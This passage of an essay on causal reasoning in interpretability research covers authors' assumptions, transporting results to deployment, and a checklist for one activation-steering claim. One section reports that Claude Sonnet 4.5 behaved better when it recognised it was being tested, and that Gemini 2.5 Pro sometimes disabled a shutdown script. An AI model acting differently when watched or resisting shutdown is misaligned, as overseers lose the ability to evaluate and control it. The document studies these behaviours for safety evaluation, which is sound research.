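The audit has serious weaknesses. Lin and Liu chose the papers deliberately instead of sampling them, and only one person coded the first ten. For the other 30, the coders saw only the title, abstract and publication details. They could hardly have found a dedicated section that way, so those 30 papers add almost nothing to what Lin and Liu call their robust finding, that such sections are absent. Even if the first ten were a random sample, finding no such sections in them would be compatible with up to about a quarter of all papers having one.

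The coders also disagreed a good deal. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.26 on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions and 0.43 on whether it used a validation score as causal support. The audit is therefore reasonable evidence that the practice occurs in well-known papers, but poor evidence of how common it is.

The remedy that Lin and Liu propose doesn't depend on the exact numbers. They want authors to follow five rules:

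1. Say in the abstract whether the paper makes a causal claim or reports an association.
2. If the claim is causal, name the identification strategy, meaning the reason why the evidence should single out this cause.
3. List the assumptions in a numbered section, with the reasons for believing each one.
4. For each core assumption, test it, show how the conclusion would change if it were false, or say what finding would count against it.
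5. Discuss how the conclusions change if the key assumptions fail.

For the GPT-2 circuit, the list would include the assumptions that the circuit contains every pathway for the task and that patching doesn't activate other pathways.

Some researchers object that the field is engineering, not causal science. Lin and Liu reply that the rules don't apply to engineers who avoid causal language. A more serious objection is that authors will paste in the same paragraph every time. The fourth rule is the best protection against this, because readers can't learn from stock phrases which result would prove an assumption wrong.

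### Whether control is enough without identification

Other researchers think this attention to mechanisms is misplaced. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), by Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind, explains why the team gave up trying to reverse-engineer networks completely. In a Google DeepMind summary of the essay, the team says it was disappointed by progress towards full understanding. It now starts from a goal that matters for safety, chooses a "proxy task" that today's models can be tested on, and uses the simplest method that works. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, lists this pragmatic approach as one of six research programmes in the field.

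Their leading example is Anthropic's safety testing of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour on existing tests had unexpectedly fallen to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector associated with that recognition, the rate rose to about 8%. They did not have to work out how the model recognises a test, and sparse autoencoders did no better than plain steering.

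The DeepMind team studied a similar case, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script while solving maths problems. They read the model's written reasoning and suspected that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they added a sentence giving priority to shutdown, the model always complied. This was also a causal experiment, but it changed the prompt rather than the activations.

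Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the main danger is overfitting to the proxy. They imagine a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would do very well on a benchmark of these but miss a model that deceives strategically.

Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a proxy is informative only if it depends on something that also matters outside the proxy. They cite edits to a model's knowledge that stop working when someone rephrases the question. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay defending full understanding, compares the pragmatic approach to changing settings at random until broken software works again, without knowing when the fix will fail. A commenter answers that full understanding is probably unattainable, partly because networks compensate when researchers remove components.

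Both sides cite the same failure. Many researchers expected probes built on sparse autoencoders to work better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly didn't. Nanda and colleagues argue that this shows the value of proxy tasks, which exposed the mistake. Joshi and colleagues argue that attention to identification would have made the failure predictable. But they acknowledge that nobody has yet tested whether their framework can predict such failures, so the pragmatists have the better record for now.

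How well a causal effect must be identified depends on how the claim will be used. The steering result gives good reason to distrust the 0% misbehaviour rate, provided that an unrelated vector of the same size doesn't also produce misbehaviour. It supports much less strongly the claim that Sonnet 4.5 would misbehave 8% of the time in real use. Steering removed the recognition only partly, which could make 8% too low, and it may have disturbed the model in other ways, which could make it too high. The figure also comes from test scenarios, which may differ from what users ask for.

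### When a conclusion carries over

Transport means applying a causal conclusion from the setting where it was tested to another setting. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, observe that researchers tend to list threats to a result but rarely state the assumptions under which it would carry over. They represent those assumptions by adding markers labelled S to a causal graph. An arrow from S to a variable means that the mechanism determining that variable may differ between the two settings. Leaving out the arrow assumes that the mechanism is the same in both.

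Suppose a company tests a steering vector that makes a model refuse more harmful requests. In the test, a coin toss decides whether to apply it. In deployment, the company applies it more often to requests that look suspicious. The type of request (T) therefore affects both steering (V) and refusal (R), and steering affects refusal, which gives the arrows T → V, T → R and V → R. What the company can conclude depends on where the S arrow points:

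- S → V: the company chooses differently when to steer. It can ignore this difference, because the experiment measured what steering does no matter who decides to use it.
- S → T: users send a different mixture of requests. The company can reweight the test results to match the new mixture.
- S → R: the model responds differently to the same type of request with the same steering, perhaps after an update. The test results then don't carry over, and the company needs a new experiment, unless its deployment records are enough to identify the effect.

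The formula for reweighting is

P\*(r | do(v)) = Σ_t P(r | do(v), t) P\*(t)

where the star marks deployment. The first term on the right comes from the experiment, and the second needs only a count of each type of request in deployment. Here are some invented figures for harmful requests:

| Type of request | Refused without steering | Refused with steering | Share in test | Share in deployment |
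|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 60% | 95% | 80% | 30% |
| Disguised | 20% | 30% | 20% | 70% |

Steering raises the refusal rate by 35 points for direct requests and 10 points for disguised ones. In the test, 80% of requests are direct, so the average effect is 0.8 × 35 + 0.2 × 10 = 30 points. In deployment, only 30% are direct, so the average effect is 0.3 × 35 + 0.7 × 10 = 17.5 points. A report that steering "raises refusals by 30 points" would be accurate for the test but would overstate the effect in deployment by 12.5 points, even though the model is the same.

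*Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals* (2026) also assumes that results within each type stay the same when it adjusts benchmark scores to a deployment mixture. Reweighting also requires every type to appear in the test, because weighting cannot recover cases that are absent from the data, as *Rethinking external validation for the target population* (2026) warns about medical prediction models. Suppose that 30% of deployed requests are direct, 50% use the old kind of disguise, and 20% use a new kind. The known types contribute 10.5 + 5 = 15.5 points to the overall effect. If the model refuses 40% of the new kind without steering, steering could change that rate by −40 to +60 points, so the overall effect lies between 15.5 − 8 = 7.5 and 15.5 + 12 = 27.5 points.

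The choice of variable to reweight by also matters. Suppose nobody has recorded which requests are disguised, but disguised requests tend to be longer, and requests in deployment are longer than in the test. If they are longer because more of them are disguised, steering will help less than it did in the test, and reweighting by length will correct only part of the error. If they are longer because the app adds a long greeting to every request, which has no effect on refusal, the original estimate of 30 points still holds and reweighting would make it worse. We can't tell these situations apart from length alone. Pearl and Bareinboim make the same point using language skills as a stand-in for age in Los Angeles and New York.

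Sometimes the settings differ in how a mediator responds to the cause. In the previous section's example, a model checked 70% of its long answers and 20% of its short ones, and long reasoning raised accuracy by 20.5 points. Suppose a second model checks only 40% of its long answers but is otherwise the same. Its accuracy would be 0.6 × 55 + 0.4 × 80 = 65% with long reasoning and 52% with short reasoning, so the effect would be 13 points. We can calculate this from the first model's experiment and the second model's records, as long as nothing confounds length and checking in those records.

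When several studies disagree, it is better to work out which parts of each apply to the new setting and combine only those than to average the results, which is the usual remedy. Pearl describes such averaging as "averaging apples and oranges to infer properties of bananas". For instance, averaging the 30-point and 17.5-point effects would give a number that is right for neither mixture.

Recent experiments on language models suggest that one part of a conclusion may carry over to other models when another part doesn't. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that steering could switch the output language of models from four families, but the most effective layers differed greatly between models. Somebody working with a new model could reasonably expect steering to work but would have to search for the best layer again.

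*Patterning in Practice* (2026) tested a way of reweighting training data to remove biases from reward models, which score answers during training. The researchers calculated the weights on Gemma 2 9B and reused them for other models. On a hard test, two versions of the weights improved the smaller Gemma 2 2B by 16.0 and 8.3 percentage points, compared with 5.7 for a rival method fitted to that model. The same two versions improved Llama 3.1 8B by only 2.8 and 1.9 points, compared with 9.2 for the rival.

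A fair test of whether an effect carries over to new conditions uses settings chosen beforehand. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) chose the steering strength using English prompts, then used the same strength for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. It compared each result with the unsteered model in the same language, so that an existing weakness in Korean, for example, would not be mistaken for an effect of steering.

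### A checklist, applied to one claim

*When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) studies whether a model has settled on an answer before stating it. In a pilot experiment, the researchers changed activations at the last position in the text and recalculated a score showing which of a fixed set of answers the model favoured. Changes at layer 24 had the largest effect. At the greatest strength tested, 68% of cases moved in the intended direction, by an average of 0.115, while the average distance from the point where the model's preference would switch was about 2.58. The researchers describe this as evidence of "local causal sensitivity", not causal control over the answer.

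| Question | Answer for this claim |
|---|---|
| What did the researchers change, and what did they measure? | Activations at the last position, and the score for the favoured answer |
| What level of evidence is this? | Intervention |
| What level does the wording need? | Intervention, since "sensitivity" means only that the score responds |
| What must we assume? | Steering moves the score by changing which answer the model favours, and not, for example, by disturbing the format of its reply |
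| What else could explain the result? | An irrelevant vector might move about half the cases the intended way, so 68% needs a placebo for comparison. Layer 24 was also the best of several settings, so luck may have inflated its result |
| Where should it hold? | On similar prompts only. Patterns found with one wording of the prompt, or one set of answer words, carried over poorly to others, even after a simple rescaling |

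A reader can accept the claim as the researchers worded it, with some caution about the size of the effect, but should reject a headline such as "steering layer 24 controls the model's answer." The average shift is less than a twentieth of the average distance to the switching point, so steering would change the preferred answer only in cases that were already close to switching. To support a claim of control, researchers would need to report how many answers changed.
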